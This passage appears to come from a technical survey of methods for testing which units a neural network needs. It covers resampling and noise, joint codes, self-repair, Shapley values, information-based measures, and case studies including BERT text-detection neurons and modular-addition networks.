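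Resampling a single unit leaves accuracy at 100%, even though the network uses that unit on every input, where it supplies a third of the sum. Resampling a unit with an outgoing weight of zero would give the same result. Random controls don't help to distinguish the two cases, because resampling an idle control unit also does no damage. Researchers can distinguish them by disrupting another unit first. When one copy is already disrupted, resampling a second lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, whereas resampling a unit with a zero outgoing weight has no effect, whatever else is disrupted.

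The loss can also reveal a unit's contribution. If the network turns its sum into a probability with a sigmoid, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−*m*)), where *m* is the sum multiplied by the label. In the intact network, *m* is always 3. Resampling one unit reduces *m* to 1 on half the inputs, which raises the average loss from 0.05 to 0.18 while accuracy stays at 100%.

Noise results are harder to interpret than resampling results. At σ = 1, the network is still 96% accurate with noise in all three units, partly because the units' errors tend to cancel. At σ = 3, noise in one unit alone lowers accuracy to 84%, although the other two still hold the whole answer. Accuracy falls because the noise disturbs the sum, so the drop doesn't show that the network needs the information in that unit.

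### Joint codes

Selection methods that score units one at a time miss joint codes such as exclusive-or, in which the answer depends on whether two units differ. Yet resampling either unit reduces accuracy to 50%.

The missed units may then end up among the controls. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and disrupting the 10 identified ones lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Two of the other 90 units form a joint code, so disrupting either or both lowers accuracy by 50 points, while disrupting the remaining 88 has no effect. A random control set of 10 includes at least one of the pair 21% of the time. The controls therefore lower accuracy by about 10.5 points on average, and the identified units look no more important than random ones. Most control sets do no damage, so a plot of every control result would show a large group at zero and a small one at 50. Such a split is a good reason to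 look for important units in the control pool.

Bohm and colleagues found the joint code in a network of evolved logic gates with eight memory units. The network read one binary digit at a time and had to report the digits it had received one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 produced a network that did this perfectly. In one of these, predicting the output for the longest delay required two memory units together. They compare this to encryption, with each unit acting as the key to the other. They found such codes often, although some of their perfect networks had a single predictive unit for each output.

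They searched for these codes by measuring how much information each combination of memory units had about each output. Eight units have only 255 combinations, but the number roughly doubles with each added unit. Starting with the smallest sets and stopping at the first that predicts the output well enough saves computation, but it doesn't help when no small set predicts well enough.

Bohm and colleagues also warn that when several sets of units predict the same output, one may cause it while the others only correlate with it. Disrupting one set can therefore make the network fail even if another set carries the same information. For example, if two units both encode the label but the output depends on only one of them, disrupting that one reduces accuracy to chance.

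### Self-repair

Later layers can compensate for damage while the network is still processing the same input. Researchers call this self-repair, although the network's weights do not change.

For example, suppose two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, both equal 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and each case is equally common. A unit in the next layer computes

*b* = max(0, *h*₂ − *h*₁)

and the network reports the concept whenever *h*₁ + *b* is above 0.5. In the intact network *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so *b* is always 0. If a researcher zeroes *h*₁, *b* takes the value of *h*₂ and the output doesn't change. The three copies in the earlier example all contributed to the sum all the time. This backup contributes only after damage, and since *b* never varies in normal use, no method based on normal activations would select it.

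| Intervention on *h*₁ | Accuracy with the backup | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 100% | 50% |
| Resampling | 75% | 50% |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 85% | 69% |

The backup fully repairs only the damage from zeroing, because it can raise a signal that is too low but can't lower one that is too high. Resampling and noise therefore still make the network detect concepts that are absent. A unit can seem unnecessary under one intervention and useful under another because later layers compensate for some kinds of damage better than others.

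To measure the repair, a researcher can zero *h*₁ while holding *b* at its normal value of 0. Accuracy then falls to 50% instead of staying at 100%, so the backup had restored 50 percentage points. In a larger network, the researcher can similarly freeze later units at the activations they had before the damage.

Self-repair also occurs in trained language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers and found that later ones often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so practice at coping with missing units can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models and found that the repair was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

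Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the model's final normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so the step scales up everything that remains. Noise tends to make the total larger, so it would probably have the opposite effect. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to a few hidden units that normally counteract the head's contribution and do so less when the head is missing. Both studies ablated attention components, so they do not show how much repair follows damage to a handful of hidden units.

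### Disrupting several units at once

The way to look for redundancy that takes the least compute is to add noise to growing sets of units, such as the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in a ranking, and compare each set with random sets of the same size. If redundant units rank close together, performance drops once the set includes enough of them. But some selection methods separate redundant units in the ranking. For example, a probe trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes as many weights as possible to zero, often keeps one of several similar units and drops the rest, so the growing set may never include the others.

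Testing every pair of units avoids depending on a ranking. If disrupting two units together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, each probably compensates for the loss of the other. If it does less, they may form a joint code, since disrupting the second half of a code does no further harm once the first half is gone. The number of pairs rises quickly, from 4,950 among 100 units to about 26 billion among the 229,376 units of the smallest model that Li and Subramani tested. Testing pairs can also miss larger groups. For example, zeroing any two of the three copies leaves accuracy at 100%.

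Shapley values, which come from game theory, take all combinations into account. The researcher disrupts the units one at a time in some order and records how much performance falls when each unit's turn comes. A unit's Shapley value is the average of those falls over every possible order. As a formula, with *n* units,

Shapley value of unit *i* = (1 ÷ *n*!) × sum over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

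where *S* is the set of units still intact just after *i*'s turn, and *v* is the network's performance with only the listed units intact.

In the three-copy network, with each unit resampled independently, resampling a unit lowers accuracy by 0 points if it comes first and by 25 points if it comes second or third. Averaged over all orders, this gives each unit a Shapley value of 16.7 points. The three values add up to the full 50-point drop from 100% to 50%. Testing the units one at a time would have shown no drop for any of them.

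However, units can matter in different ways and still have the same Shapley value. Suppose two units are copies of the label, and damage occurs only when both are zeroed. Zeroing the first does 0 points of damage and zeroing the second does 50, so each has a value of 25. In an exclusive-or pair, zeroing the first does 50 points of damage and zeroing the second adds none, so each again has a value of 25. The intact network can do without either one of the copies, but it needs both units in the exclusive-or pair. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check the results of zeroing each unit alone and both together.

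Shapley values also give a lot of weight to badly damaged networks. When units are disabled in random order, half the others are already disabled, on average, by the time a given unit's turn comes. The values may therefore depend heavily on conditions that never occur in normal use.

The exact calculation requires testing every combination of units, and 20 units have more than a million combinations. Researchers usually sample random orders instead, but even one order needs about as many tests as there are units. For a language model, the practical options are to treat each group of units as a single unit or to restrict the calculation to a short list of units.

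### A game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with Shapley values in their Space Invaders network, which had 19 neurons (12 inputs, six outputs and one hidden unit) and 51 connections. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for people. They disconnected each neuron and each connection in turn, with 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. Testing every combination of neurons would have required 524,288 lesions, so they estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orderings of the neurons and another 1,000 of the connections. These gave about 70,000 different combinations.

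Single-neuron lesions and Shapley values gave different answers about which neurons mattered most. Disconnecting either of two input neurons did more harm than disconnecting any other single neuron, but neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. Removing neuron 0 had little effect, even though cutting its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". One of the inputs, neuron −4, drove it strongly, and its connection to itself limited its activity. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive, so the agent too often did nothing and its score fell. Also cutting the connection from neuron −4 restored the score, because nothing was then driving neuron 0. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 alone made no difference. Single lesions therefore did not show that this connection was harmful, although it had a large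 negative Shapley value.

This is the Sprague effect in an artificial network. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased picture and are better suited to testing a specific hypothesis than to mapping what each part of a network does. They also found that a lesion's effect on correlations between neurons' activity agreed with the single-lesion ranking but not with the Shapley values. Such agreement can be falsely reassuring, because both measures come from the same single lesions and miss the same interactions.

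The single lesion of neuron 0 did correctly show that the network can play about as well without that neuron, so the neuron is not necessary in the sense that a noise test tries to establish. The mechanism also explains why the self-connection matters better than it explains why the whole neuron matters, since removing the whole neuron also stops it from taking over. The lesions were disconnections, and noise might have produced a different ranking.

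### Information that only one unit supplies

A different approach estimates from the activations alone how much would be lost with each unit. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define a unit's vulnerability as the share of a layer's information about the label that is available only with that unit:

*v*ᵢ = I(*X*ᵢ; *Y* | all other units) ÷ I(all units; *Y*)

Here *X*ᵢ is the unit's activation and *Y* is the label. The top line is the information about the label that the unit adds beyond all the other activations in the layer. If three units each copy the label, this quantity is zero for every unit. If the label is the exclusive-or of three units, each has a vulnerability of 1, because losing any one of them destroys all the information about the label. The measure detects joint codes that single-unit scores miss.

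Gutknecht and colleagues tested this on small networks that read handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of five neurons. They limited every activation to eight levels so they could calculate the information directly. They zeroed each hidden neuron separately in 10 trained networks, for a total of 150 lesions, and compared the resulting fall in test accuracy with the neuron's vulnerability. The rank correlation was 0.72 overall, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the three layers. Five simpler measures, including the size of a neuron's weights and the spread of its activations, did not predict the damage consistently in all three layers.

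The researchers also trained networks while silencing one random neuron of a chosen layer on every pass. This form of dropout reduced the layer's vulnerability by a factor of roughly 100. Zeroing a neuron in such a layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the standard networks.

The match with lesion damage is imperfect because vulnerability measures what information remains, while damage also depends on whether later layers can use it. If the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability, the two are related by

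rise in loss = *v*ᵢ × I(all units; *Y*) + change in mismatch

where the mismatch is how much worse the network does than the best possible reader of the same activations. When the output depends on only one of two copies of the label, that copy has a vulnerability of zero, but disrupting it ruins the network's performance. All the damage is mismatch, because the information is still there and the later weights don't use it. This is why Gutknecht and colleagues treat vulnerability as giving a lower bound on the damage.

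The bound assumes that the intact network makes good use of its activations. If a unit holds information found nowhere else but has an outgoing weight of zero, its vulnerability is high, yet disrupting it does nothing. The bound also assumes that the intervention removes all of a unit's information, as zeroing, mean replacement and resampling do. Additive noise leaves some of it in place, so the unavoidable damage can be smaller.

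Vulnerability needs only one calculation per unit, but each calculation involves the joint pattern of the whole layer. In a wide layer, nearly every training example may have its own pattern of activations, which would stay unique if any one unit were removed. The label can then always be recovered in principle, so every vulnerability is close to zero. This probably helps to explain why Gutknecht and colleagues found vulnerabilities of about zero in every layer of a larger image-reconstruction network, which had up to 2,048 activations per layer. When every unit scores about zero, a researcher can't use the scores to choose which units to test.

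### Protecting the identified units

The reverse test for sufficiency, which disrupts everything except the identified units, can detect a redundant unit that an ordinary test misses. In the three-copy network, zeroing one unit does no damage. Zeroing the other two instead also does no damage, which shows that the first unit can support the task alone.

*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) used a version of this test to evaluate its method for finding "critical neurons". The method looks for a small set of neurons in each layer that contains the layer's information about a chosen output, and uses a statistical filter to limit false discoveries. The researchers applied the method to a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and another that sorted photographs into animals and objects.

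For each neuron they drew a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by

2^(−*γs*)

where *s* was 1 for a protected neuron and 0 for any other, and *γ* set the strength of the protection. They then rescaled the noise to the chosen level. With *γ* = 1, a protected neuron got half as much noise as it would have without protection, and with *γ* = 5 it got 1/32 as much. The protected neurons were therefore never completely free of noise. The random numbers were also never negative, so the noise pushed activations upwards on average as well as making them less precise.

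Vu and colleagues compared the neurons NeuCEPT selected with those selected by four methods that estimate each neuron's contribution to the output. They used the same random numbers for all five, so only the choice of protected neurons could cause a difference. In most of the experiments, the network stayed more accurate when they protected NeuCEPT's neurons. This is good evidence that NeuCEPT's selections preserved more of what the network needed than the others did. But the comparison they describe doesn't include a randomly chosen set of the same size, which would be needed to show how much accuracy is preserved by protecting any set of that many neurons.

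Noise can also make a sufficient set fail the reverse test. Suppose the three copies share a layer with 97 units that are normally zero, and all 100 feed the output with equal weights. Together, the copies contribute +3 or −3 to the sum. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each of the other 97 units adds noise with σ ≈ 4.9 to the sum, and accuracy falls to 73% although all three copies are intact. Replacing those 97 units with their means would leave accuracy at 100%. A failed reverse test is therefore weak evidence against sufficiency when the noise comes from many units.

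### Text-detection neurons in BERT

Redundancy is a likely explanation for a recent null result. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written from human text in BERT, an older language model that turns text into numerical representations. They recorded activations at a special token that stands for the whole text. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 768 activations at that token, and they counted each of the 9,216 as a neuron.

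The researchers studied six text generators separately, with 7,500 texts for each, half of them written by humans. A probe with an L1 penalty selected between 53 and 92 neurons. A second probe, trained on all 9,216 neurons, classified between 90.5% and 98.8% of texts correctly. They then replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages and measured how much the second probe's accuracy fell. As controls, they did the same with 20 random sets of neurons of the same size.

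| Generator | Accuracy before | Fall, selected neurons (points) | Fall, random neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| MPT | 97.2% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 1.06 | 0.06 |

Each figure is an average over 15 runs. For the first five generators, the fall was smaller than its standard deviation across runs. Each run tested about 1,500 texts, so a fall of 0.11 percentage points means fewer than two extra mistakes. The fall for Cohere was about 16 extra mistakes per run, well above the random baseline. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that the signal for Cohere's text is less widely spread.

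The selected neurons do carry information. For each generator, a probe that used only the 45 to 62 most consistently selected neurons was still 86.5% to 97.2% accurate. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is redundant and thousands of other neurons make up for the missing ones. Training a new probe without the selected neurons would test this directly.

Swapping activations gave a different result. When the researchers copied the selected neurons' activations from an AI-written text into a human one, the probe changed its answer to "AI" for 1.07% to 8.15% of texts, depending on the generator, or 10 to 16 times the rate for random neurons. Copying from human to AI-written text changed 0.65% to 5.74% of answers, or 7 to 12 times the random rate. The researchers interpret this second result as evidence that the neurons are partly necessary.

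That interpretation seems too strong, because a swap adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. In the three-copy network, accuracy falls to zero when two units are given values from an input with the opposite label, but stays at 100% when the same two units are set to their means. The BERT swaps show that the probe is more sensitive to the selected neurons than to random ones. Mean replacement is a better test of necessity, and for five of the six generators it provides little evidence that the selected neurons are necessary.

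All these results describe the second probe rather than BERT. Nobody had trained this BERT model to detect AI-written text, and the researchers altered the recorded activations after the model had finished running. Changing a neuron in the first layer therefore had no effect on the second layer, and self-repair could not occur. The researchers also trained the second probe with an L2 penalty, which may have made it more tolerant of missing neurons. The penalty discourages large weights, so it tends to spread weight across neurons that carry similar information. With ten identical neurons, such a probe would give each a tenth of the total weight, and losing one would matter little. A network that had learned the task itself might rely much more heavily on a few of them.

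## Trials on networks whose inner workings are known

The BERT result could mean that other neurons supply the same information, or that the classifier hardly uses the selected neurons. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows in advance which neurons the classifier needs. Researchers can check how far to trust a necessity test by running it on a network whose needed units are already known, then counting how many needed units it misses and how many unneeded units it wrongly marks as necessary.

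Some researchers have built networks from parts with known functions, and others have trained networks on tasks simple enough that they could work out afterwards how the networks solved them. No trial described here fully calibrates noise injection. In the most careful trial, the researchers zeroed the units instead of adding noise.

### Ten digit detectors in one network

Hintze and Adami trained ten small networks, each to distinguish one numeral from the other nine. Each had 784 inputs, two hidden units and one output. They then joined the ten into a single network with 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, set every weight between different small networks to zero, and did no further training. The combined network's answer is the numeral with the highest output. Only the two hidden units trained on the numeral 3 connect to the output for 3, so we know before any test which units produce that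 output.

For comparison, an ordinary 20-unit network trained on all ten numerals at once reached 96% accuracy after 43 passes through the training images. The separate detectors reached 98% but took much longer to train.

The joined network's connections show which units feed each output, but not which numerals each unit carries information about. A handwritten 1 can look like a 7, so units trained to detect one may also respond to the other.

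### Relay information

Hintze and Adami wanted a measure of how much information passes from the input to the output through a particular set of units. They called it relay information and defined it as

relay information = I(*label*; *answer*; *R* | *rest*)

Here *label* is the correct numeral, *answer* is the network's choice, *R* is the chosen set of hidden units and *rest* is all the other hidden units. The expression measures the information that the label, the answer and *R* all share, given the state of the rest. The expression is zero if the other units determine the answer. Conditioning on the rest is meant to exclude units that don't affect the answer themselves but whose activity matches that of a unit that does.

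To calculate it, the researchers reduced each activation to "high" or "low". Twenty units then have more than a million possible patterns, far too many to sample with 60,000 images. Hintze and Adami reply that the patterns had an entropy of only 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common patterns. This entropy is almost exactly that of the ten labels. If the patterns also identify the numerals, nearly all images of a numeral must produce the same pattern, which is surprising for a network that misreads about 4% of images. Reducing activations to high or low also discards any information in their exact size, which weak noise disturbs first.

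### Removing units one at a time

A set of 20 units has 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. To avoid checking them all, Hintze and Adami used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with all 20 units in *R*, tries removing each one, and permanently removes the unit whose removal reduces relay information the least. It repeats this until no units are left, which takes 210 calculations. On a desktop computer, the greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten numerals, compared with about 24 hours to check every subset.

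In a full search run as a check, fewer than 0.9% of subsets had more relay information than the ones the algorithm found. The algorithm therefore finds very good sets, but this figure alone does not show that it usually finds the best, since 0.9% of a million subsets is 9,000.

Redundancy is one reason the algorithm can fail. Hintze and Adami imagine a network in which three units relay the information and two others also hold all of it. Once only these five remain, removing any one of them loses no information, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing which to remove. Whichever group loses a unit first, the other becomes the "crucial" set. The researchers suggest following every such branch, which would take much more computing time, but they did not try it because they did not expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks.

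### Essential and redundant units

The *essentiality* of a unit is the relay information lost when that unit alone is removed from the full set. A meaningless or redundant unit should have an essentiality of zero.

Whether a redundant unit scores zero depends on how the calculation treats a removed unit. Suppose two units are exact copies and one is removed. If the removed copy still counts as part of the known rest, the remaining copy adds nothing, so relay information falls to zero and the removed unit looks indispensable. If the calculation ignores the removed copy, the remaining one still supplies all the information and nothing is lost. The general formula implies the first treatment, but the published algorithm uses the second, which fits the researchers' description of redundant units.

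Essentiality also misses units that matter only after another unit has been removed, so Hintze and Adami calculated a running total too. The algorithm adds up the information lost as it removes units, and each unit's *importance* is the total at the point of its removal. This gives credit to the last members of a joint code, even though removing them seems to lose no information because the code is already broken. However, a unit can also score highly just because the algorithm removed it late.

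In the joined network, both measures picked out the correct pair of units for each numeral, apart from some sampling noise and one exception. Unit 16 had high importance for the numeral 1 but an essentiality of zero, so it appeared to relay information about 1s while being redundant. If the units are numbered in the order of the numerals, unit 16 belongs to a different detector and has no connection to the output for 1. It could then affect the recognition of 1s only by raising or lowering another numeral's output.

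In the ordinary network, information about each numeral was spread over many units with no clear pattern. Many units that relayed information were not essential, which suggests that other units held the same information. Testing single units would have revealed the structure of the joined network but not that of the ordinary one.

### Does relay information predict damage?

Hintze and Adami disabled sets of units by zeroing them, because random values would have left the units active. Their experiment therefore shows how well relay information predicts damage from zeroing, not from noise.

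Larger sets usually relay more information, and zeroing them usually does more damage. A correlation between relay information and damage could therefore arise from size alone. To check this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted damage from a set's size and its relay information about a numeral. Relay information was the much stronger predictor. They report that it explained at least 75% of the variance in damage in the joined network (r² above 0.75) and at least 45% in the ordinary one.

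These percentages may slightly overstate how much relay information explains, because the r² of a regression with two predictors normally measures what both explain together. The reported F statistic is above 150,000, which suggests that the regression used a very large number of subsets. These subsets overlap heavily, so they are not independent observations, and the F statistic is weaker evidence than it appears.

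The drop from 75% to 45% matters more for judging a test of necessity, because the two networks have the same number of hidden units and do the same task. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker relationship to information being spread over more units. If they are right, a method can work well on a network with neatly separated parts and much less well on a network of the same size trained in the usual way.

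### What noise would do to the joined network

Because the wiring is known, we can work out roughly how noise would have changed the result. Suppose that each detector outputs +1 for its own numeral and −1 for any other, that all numerals are equally common, and that the network chooses at random when outputs tie. Zeroing the two hidden units of the detector for 3 fixes its output at a constant, say −1, while adding very strong noise to them makes its output +1 or −1 at random.

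| Output of the detector for 3 | Accuracy on 3s | Accuracy on other numerals | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always −1 | 10% | 100% | 91% |
| +1 or −1 at random | 55% | 75% | 73% |

Noise causes more errors overall but fewer on the numeral the units help to recognise. When noise raises the output for 3 to +1, an image of a 7 produces a tie between 3 and 7, and the network gets half of those cases wrong. A researcher who relied on noise alone would conclude that these two units help to recognise every numeral.

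Zeroing the hidden units looks specific here only because of the constant output it happens to leave. If it left the output at +1 instead, the network would get every 3 right and half of everything else wrong. So even when the wiring is known, it is worth checking which errors an intervention causes as well as how many.

### The warning about noise in idle units

Hintze and Adami warn that noise in units without function or information can disturb the outputs, citing Bohm and colleagues and a 2022 master's thesis by Sella, *Tracing Computations in Deep Neural Networks*. The robustness test that Bohm and colleagues report used mutations, not noise in hidden units. But the warning holds regardless of what those studies found, as the example of a silent unit with a large outgoing weight shows.

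Researchers evolved networks to steer a paddle that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, depending on the block's size and direction. For each network that did this perfectly, they made 100 mutated copies and divided the copies' average score by the original's. They measured complexity by counting the links needed to trace the flow of information from one time step to the next. The more complex networks lost more performance, both among networks made of logic gates and among recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs. The recurrent networks all had the same number of genetic sites coding for weights and biases, so the result for them can't be explained by complex networks having more sites to mutate.

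Mutations affect a network at random, so the test measures how fragile the whole network is without showing which units it needs. On the question of which units are needed, Bohm and colleagues' study is more useful as a warning about relying on wiring. They knew every connection in their logic-gate networks and used the connections to rule out some units that predicted a later state without causing it. In one network, however, two sets of units each predicted the next state of a memory unit, and the wiring allowed either set to be the cause. The sets differed by only one unit, which was a sensor in one set and another memory unit in the other. Intervening on those two units could have shown which set was the cause.

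The result of a test can also depend on when the noise is added. In one of the simplest networks, the sensors helped position the paddle early in a block's fall. During the last quarter of the fall, the paddle's movement depended on memory and the sensors no longer influenced it. Adding noise to the sensors only at that stage would probably have had no effect.

### Spread-out information and noise at the inputs

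An earlier comparison of network types links the spread of information to vulnerability. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) evolved three types of network to do a simpler version of the block-catching task: Markov Brains (networks of logic gates), recurrent neural networks, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design). They evolved 400 populations of each type and analysed only the networks that handled all 64 test situations correctly: 154 Markov Brains, 130 recurrent networks and 64 LSTMs.

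The researchers measured how much information each hidden unit held about a block's size, direction and position beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. They called information "smeared" if one unit held several of these concepts or several units held the same one. For example, if a unit holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about position and 0.3 about size, its score is the sum of the smaller value from each pair of concepts, or 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A unit that holds only one concept scores zero.

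In the robustness test, each sensor reading had a set probability of being replaced with a random 0 or 1, and each network ran 20 times at each noise level. Markov Brains had the least smeared information and tolerated noise best, followed by LSTMs and then recurrent networks.

This is weak evidence that smearing causes vulnerability. Hintze and colleagues fitted their trend line to the averages of just three types of network, which also differ in other ways. Markov Brains use binary values and sparse connections, while the other two use continuous values and connect nearly everything to everything. They also put the noise in the sensors, so it reached every unit that depended on the sensors. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the damage caused by noise in a few chosen hidden units. Storing the same information several times can even protect a network, as it did in the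 example with three copies of the label.

In *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained 100 digit-reading networks with 20 hidden units at each of several dropout rates. They used relay information to measure smearing, then attacked the networks with images altered slightly in the direction most likely to cause errors. Dropout made networks more resistant to the attack within a certain range of rates, but it also increased smearing over a wide range. Yet networks with less smearing were more resistant. Sardar and colleagues suggest trying to reduce smearing even though dropout helps. Since dropout can raise both smearing and resistance, the amount of smearing alone is a poor guide to how a network will respond to a disturbance.

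### Networks that add on a clock face

Researchers can also obtain a known network by training one and then working out how it operates. A popular task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that several kinds of network solve this task in essentially the same way.

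In their account, the total input to a typical hidden unit rises and falls in a wave as each number being added goes round the clock. The unit's frequency is the number of times the wave repeats in one full circle, and units with the same frequency form a cluster. The clusters together give every possible answer a score. In an idealised version, the score of answer *k* to the sum *a* + *b* on a clock with *n* numbers is

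score(*k*) = sum over all frequencies *f* of cos(2π*f*(*k* − *a* − *b*) ÷ *n*)

Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. For other answers, the waves are out of step and the total is lower.

This formula predicts what happens when a researcher removes a whole cluster. The table uses a clock with 91 numbers and the frequencies 8, 25 and 35, which McCracken and colleagues found in one of their networks. The lead is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer.

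| Frequencies left | Accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 25 and 35 | 100% | 0.59 |
| 25 and 35 | 100% | 0.17 |
| 8 and 35 | 100% | 0.12 |
| 8 and 25 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 8 only | 100% | 0.002 |
| 25 only | 100% | 0.002 |
| 35 only | 14% | 0 |

No single cluster is necessary for accuracy, although each contributes to every answer. Frequency 35 is the only one that cannot do the task alone, because it gives the same score to answers that are 13 apart and so leaves seven answers tied. Yet removing it shrinks the correct answer's lead more than removing either of the others, so it would rank last by sufficiency but first by damage to the lead. The smaller lead would show up in the loss but not in the accuracy.

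McCracken and colleagues ran two tests on the clusters of one trained network. In the first, they multiplied every weight attached to a cluster's units by *e*^*s*, where *s* was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The loss stayed stable even when the standard deviation of *s* was 0.225.

This noise is fairly mild. About two-thirds of the weights would change by a factor of between 0.80 and 1.25, and none could change sign, because *e*^*s* is always positive. A wave that is a little too tall or slightly distorted still carries most of its information. The result shows that the network tolerates imprecise weights, but it could still need every one of those clusters.

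In the second test, the researchers deleted growing numbers of units from each cluster. Two clusters consisted of four "fine-tuning" units each, which combine several related frequencies instead of following a single wave. Deleting all four units in either cluster hardly changed accuracy. Only about a quarter of the training runs produced any fine-tuning units, so most networks learn the task without them. This supports the view that accuracy does not depend on these units, though they may still improve the lead.

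The clusters can differ in size, which makes them harder to compare. One cluster of ordinary units had 14 members, so deleting it would remove more than three times as many units. The tests also used a single trained network and had no random control sets.

The mechanism is also less certain than it is for the joined digit network, because McCracken and colleagues inferred it from the networks' activations, and earlier researchers had described different mechanisms for the same task. The best support for McCracken and colleagues' account comes from a different test, in which they replaced each unit's response with a fitted wave. Accuracy remained at 100% across a wide range of training settings and in networks with one to four hidden layers. They trained ten networks at each setting and counted the setting as a failure if any network lost accuracy. This result shows that the waves are sufficient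 for the task, but not which clusters are necessary.

### From small networks to large ones

These trials can expose a faulty test, but a test that passes them may still fail on a large model. The joined digit network has one hidden layer, so no later hidden layer can compensate for the injected noise. Its detectors also don't interact until the final comparison of outputs. Both features make it easier to trace damage to the right units than in a language model.

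The check against every subset also quickly becomes impractical as the number of units grows. If 20 units take 24 hours and each extra unit doubles the time, 30 units would take nearly three years. Hintze and Adami estimate that their greedy algorithm could handle 1,000 units in a day, but both relay information and vulnerability would be very hard to estimate in a layer that wide.

A partial solution would be to plant units with known roles in a large trained network. For example, a researcher could add a unit that is always zero and give it the same outgoing weights as an existing unit. The network's answers would stay exactly the same, so any damage from noise in the new unit would wrongly suggest that the unit is necessary. The researcher could also replace one unit with two identical copies, each with outgoing weights half as large as the original's. The answers would again stay the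 same, and the researcher could check whether the test detects that the two copies hold the same information.

Planting many such units in the actual model under study would give the test's error rate in each of these two situations. These rates might not apply to units that developed during training, because their information may overlap only partly and their roles may change from one input to the next.

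## Results in trained vision and language models

For most trained networks, nobody has a list of necessary units to check a test against, so researchers have to judge a unit's importance by comparing the damage from different interventions. In an influential early comparison, the units most selective for one class of image were no more important than the rest.

### Class selectivity and damage

Morcos and colleagues studied three kinds of image classifier: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). In the convolutional networks, they treated each detector as one unit. They scored each unit as

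selectivity = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and *b* is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then zeroed each unit in turn and measured the rise in loss on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and zeroing many of the highly selective units barely raised the loss. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, zeroing selective units raised the loss no more than zeroing unselective ones. Scoring units by mutual information with the class gave similar results.

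Depth probably accounts for some of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. Selectivity increased from early to late layers, while the damage from zeroing a unit decreased. Pooling the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found a negative relationship mainly in the early layers and none in the later ones.

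The selectivity score also ignores the size of a unit's signal. A unit that averages 0.01 for cats and 0 for everything else scores 1, while a unit that averages 10 for cats and 5 for everything else scores 0.33. If their outgoing weights are similar, zeroing the second unit disturbs the next layer far more. Mutual information has the same limitation, because multiplying an activation by a constant doesn't change how much information it carries. Both scores could fail to predict damage partly because they leave out the scale of the unit's activation and weights.

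Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm performance. Their zeroing results are weak evidence for this, since a unit can be unimportant without being harmful. Leavitt and Morcos later tested the idea more directly by encouraging selectivity, and found that this can make a network generalise less well, as *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) notes.

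*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons in language models by how much information their activation carries about the type of input, and separately by how much zeroing them lowers the probability of the right answer. As in earlier work, the two measures can disagree.

### What the noise experiment measured

Morcos and colleagues also added Gaussian noise, but to every unit at once rather than to selected units. They scaled the noise to each unit's own variance and gradually increased it. They compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. The networks that had memorised labels lost accuracy at lower noise levels.

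Adding independent noise to every unit shifts the activations in a random direction, so this experiment measures how fragile the whole network is. It can't show whether selective units are more necessary than others. The finding about selectivity comes entirely from zeroing units.

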